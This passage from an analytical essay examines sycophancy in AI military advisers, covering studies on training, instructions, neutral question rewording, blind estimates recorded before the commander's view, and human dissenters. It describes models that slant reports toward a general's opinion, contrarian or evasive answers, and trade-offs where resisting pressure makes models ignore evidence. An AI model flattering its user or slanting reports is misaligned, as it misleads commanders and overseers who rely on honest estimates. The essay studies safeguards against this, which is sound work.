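If a model slants its reports, every headquarters that uses the same version has the same problem. An armed force can suspend one missile officer for slanting his reports while the others carry on, but suspending the model would take the adviser away from every headquarters at once, perhaps during a war. Officials would therefore be under pressure to leave it in place. An armed force could prepare by certifying a second model and having staffs practise without either. One advantage of sharing a model is that a single set of tests can cover every copy with the same version, instructions and data.

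A model also has no life history to examine. For a new model, the closest equivalent to the personnel file reviewed under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) is the developer's record of its training. That record may show which answers the developer rewarded, but not how the model will respond to a general's opinion of an enemy brigade. An interview would be even less useful, because a sycophantic model's answers about its own candor may only reflect what the interviewer wants to hear.

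In one respect, testers can learn more about a model than the PRP can reveal about a person. Christian and Mazor point out that nobody can tell whether bias affected a particular human decision. With a model, investigators can rerun the decision without the biasing information and compare the results. In the case of the general who sent the wrong warning at 03:20, they could do this the same morning if the unit had kept the reports, the messages and the exact version of the model.

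### Training models and officers

Kwik proposes reducing sycophancy in military systems mainly by changing the model and training its users. He argues that developers can never remove the fault completely, so armed forces will also need tools and procedures for the cases that remain. *“Digital yes-men”* (2025), a summary from his employer, the Asser Institute, says developers could train a model on exchanges in which someone challenges a mistaken assumption, and penalise it for agreeing when the user is wrong. It adds that officers could learn to avoid the wording that triggers agreement.

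Developers can penalise a model for mistaken agreement only if they know the right answer, which they seldom do for questions such as what an enemy plans to do. Bhalla and Gligorić suggest training instead on matched pairs of prompts that nudge the model in opposite directions, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. They then tested whether the models still corrected wrong answers after receiving a reference note. On fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to unsupported objections 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct a mistake when the note showed it was wrong. A military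 adviser trained this way might resist a general's hunch but also ignore a patrol report showing that the general was right.

Teaching both skills together worked better in that case, reducing Llama's yielding by 26.4 points without harming its use of evidence. But for every model, the combined training failed to improve both skills on at least one of the four question sets. Qwen3 8B rarely yielded before training, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more often on all four sets. These models have at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently, though Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in current commercial models when they used instructions instead of training.

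Training examples also need users who are right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) built 1,000 pairs of answers from trivia questions. In half of the pairs, the user was wrong and the preferred answer corrected him, and in the other half, the user was right and the preferred answer agreed. Without the second half, a model could have scored perfectly by always disagreeing.

### Why telling a model to disagree doesn't help

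The easiest remedy is a standing instruction not to be sycophantic, but it is unreliable. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, on average it sided against whichever party the user claimed to be. In tests by Bhalla and Gligorić, a similar instruction made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and Claude Haiku 4.5 more contrarian. The instruction also helped least when users sounded most certain, which is when models were most sycophantic.

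An instruction can also make an adviser vaguer. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, an instruction turned about a fifth of correct answers from DeepSeek and Doubao into uncertain ones when the models answered without reasoning first. If reports show that a riverbank is strongly held but the adviser answers that "the evidence is unclear", the commander loses a useful warning.

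Contrarian advice has the same statistical weakness as sycophantic advice. Suppose an adviser's own assessment is right 90% of the time, but it contradicts the commander regardless in half of all cases and reports its assessment honestly in the rest. It then objects 95% of the time when he is wrong and 55% of the time when he is right, so an objection is only 1.7 times as likely when he is wrong. If he was 60% sure, an objection should lower his confidence to 46%, whereas one from an equally accurate adviser that was always honest should lower it to 14%.

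The contrarian adviser's agreement is now as informative as an honest adviser's, because it agrees only when its own assessment supports the commander. Its objections are now less informative, and an adviser that always objected would tell him as little as one that always agreed. He would also learn to expect objections and dismiss them, including the one about the radar that has detected nothing.

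### Neutral questions

An officer can reduce sycophancy by asking a question instead of stating a view. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships and health with statements, beliefs and convictions that had the same content. Two language models scored the replies of three models for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher.

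Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since a reply can hardly agree too much when the user has stated no opinion. Two of the three models tested also served as the judges. The comparison of remedies is more useful. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than instructing it not to be sycophantic. This worked best when one model reworded the statement and a separate model saw only the question.

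In the false-alarm case, software could turn "I'm convinced this is an attack. Summarise the evidence for my call" into "Is this an attack? Summarise the evidence for and against." This would be more dependable than relying on a general to remember his training with four minutes left. The rewording has to keep any facts in the message. If he had written that an allied radar had just confirmed a launch, a careless rewrite would remove the most important evidence along with his opinion. Rewording the message would also do nothing about opinions in earlier messages or in the planning documents the adviser can read.

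### Recording the estimate first

A stronger protection is to record the adviser's estimate before the adviser learns what the commander thinks. Telling a model to forget the commander's opinion is a poor substitute. When Christian and Mazor asked two models to answer as though they didn't know which party was the user, both still favoured the user. Then they gave each model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself, which had read the same dispute with the parties named only by letters. This reduced sycophancy far more than any instruction did.

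Some of the bias returned when the informed model made the final decision. GPT-4.1 accepted the fresh copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. The commander should therefore see the blind estimate itself, not only a final answer that takes it into account. The software should also produce the blind estimate automatically, because in the disputes the models rarely consulted a copy on their own and often gave it too little information when they did.

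Worked examples of reasoning can achieve some of this without a second copy. Bhalla and Gligorić gave models ten examples that considered what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and then if the user had suggested nothing. On debate questions with very confident users, Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma improved but remained sycophantic, and Claude Haiku stayed contrarian. In a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence. The method is easy to add to an existing adviser, but the commander has to trust that the model set his opinion aside, whereas a blind copy never receives it.

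Christian and Mazor note that a second copy takes computing and time. The delay need not matter in a warning centre, since the software could update the blind estimate as each report arrived. By 03:16 the general's screen would already show a 5% chance of an attack. If the adviser's estimate rose to 40% after his message, the screen would show both figures and a list of any new evidence behind the change, which in this case would be empty.

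Blinding should cover only the estimate, because the adviser needs the commander's aims and the risk he will accept before it can recommend a course of action. The estimate also depends on the quality of the reports. If a staff has collected only what its commander wanted to read, the blind copy will reach his conclusion without being told it.

### A person whose job is to disagree

A human dissenter can catch errors that the adviser and commander share, if he forms his view separately. Suppose a staff officer reads the reports before he hears from either of them, and is right 80% of the time. When the commander is wrong, an adviser that mirrors him half the time endorses his view in 55% of cases. If the officer's errors are independent, the adviser and the officer both endorse it in only 11%. This falls to 2% if the adviser always makes its estimate without seeing the commander's view.

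It matters a great deal whether the officer hears the commander's view before giving his own. If he does, and follows the commander half the time, the officer and the mirroring adviser both endorse a wrong view in 33% of cases. On the Vincennes, three crew members who supported a mistaken report that the aircraft was descending may already have heard that report. A dissenter should therefore write down his estimate before the discussion starts, and someone other than the commander should write the dissenter's performance report.

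In the same example, the officer or the mirroring adviser objects to the commander's view 24% of the time when it is correct, and each objection takes time to answer. A headquarters planning next week's operation has that time. The general in the false-alarm case can't wait while his deputy reads seven reports and prepares a counter-argument, but she can answer one question that they agreed on before the shift began: which sensor should have detected this by now and hasn't?
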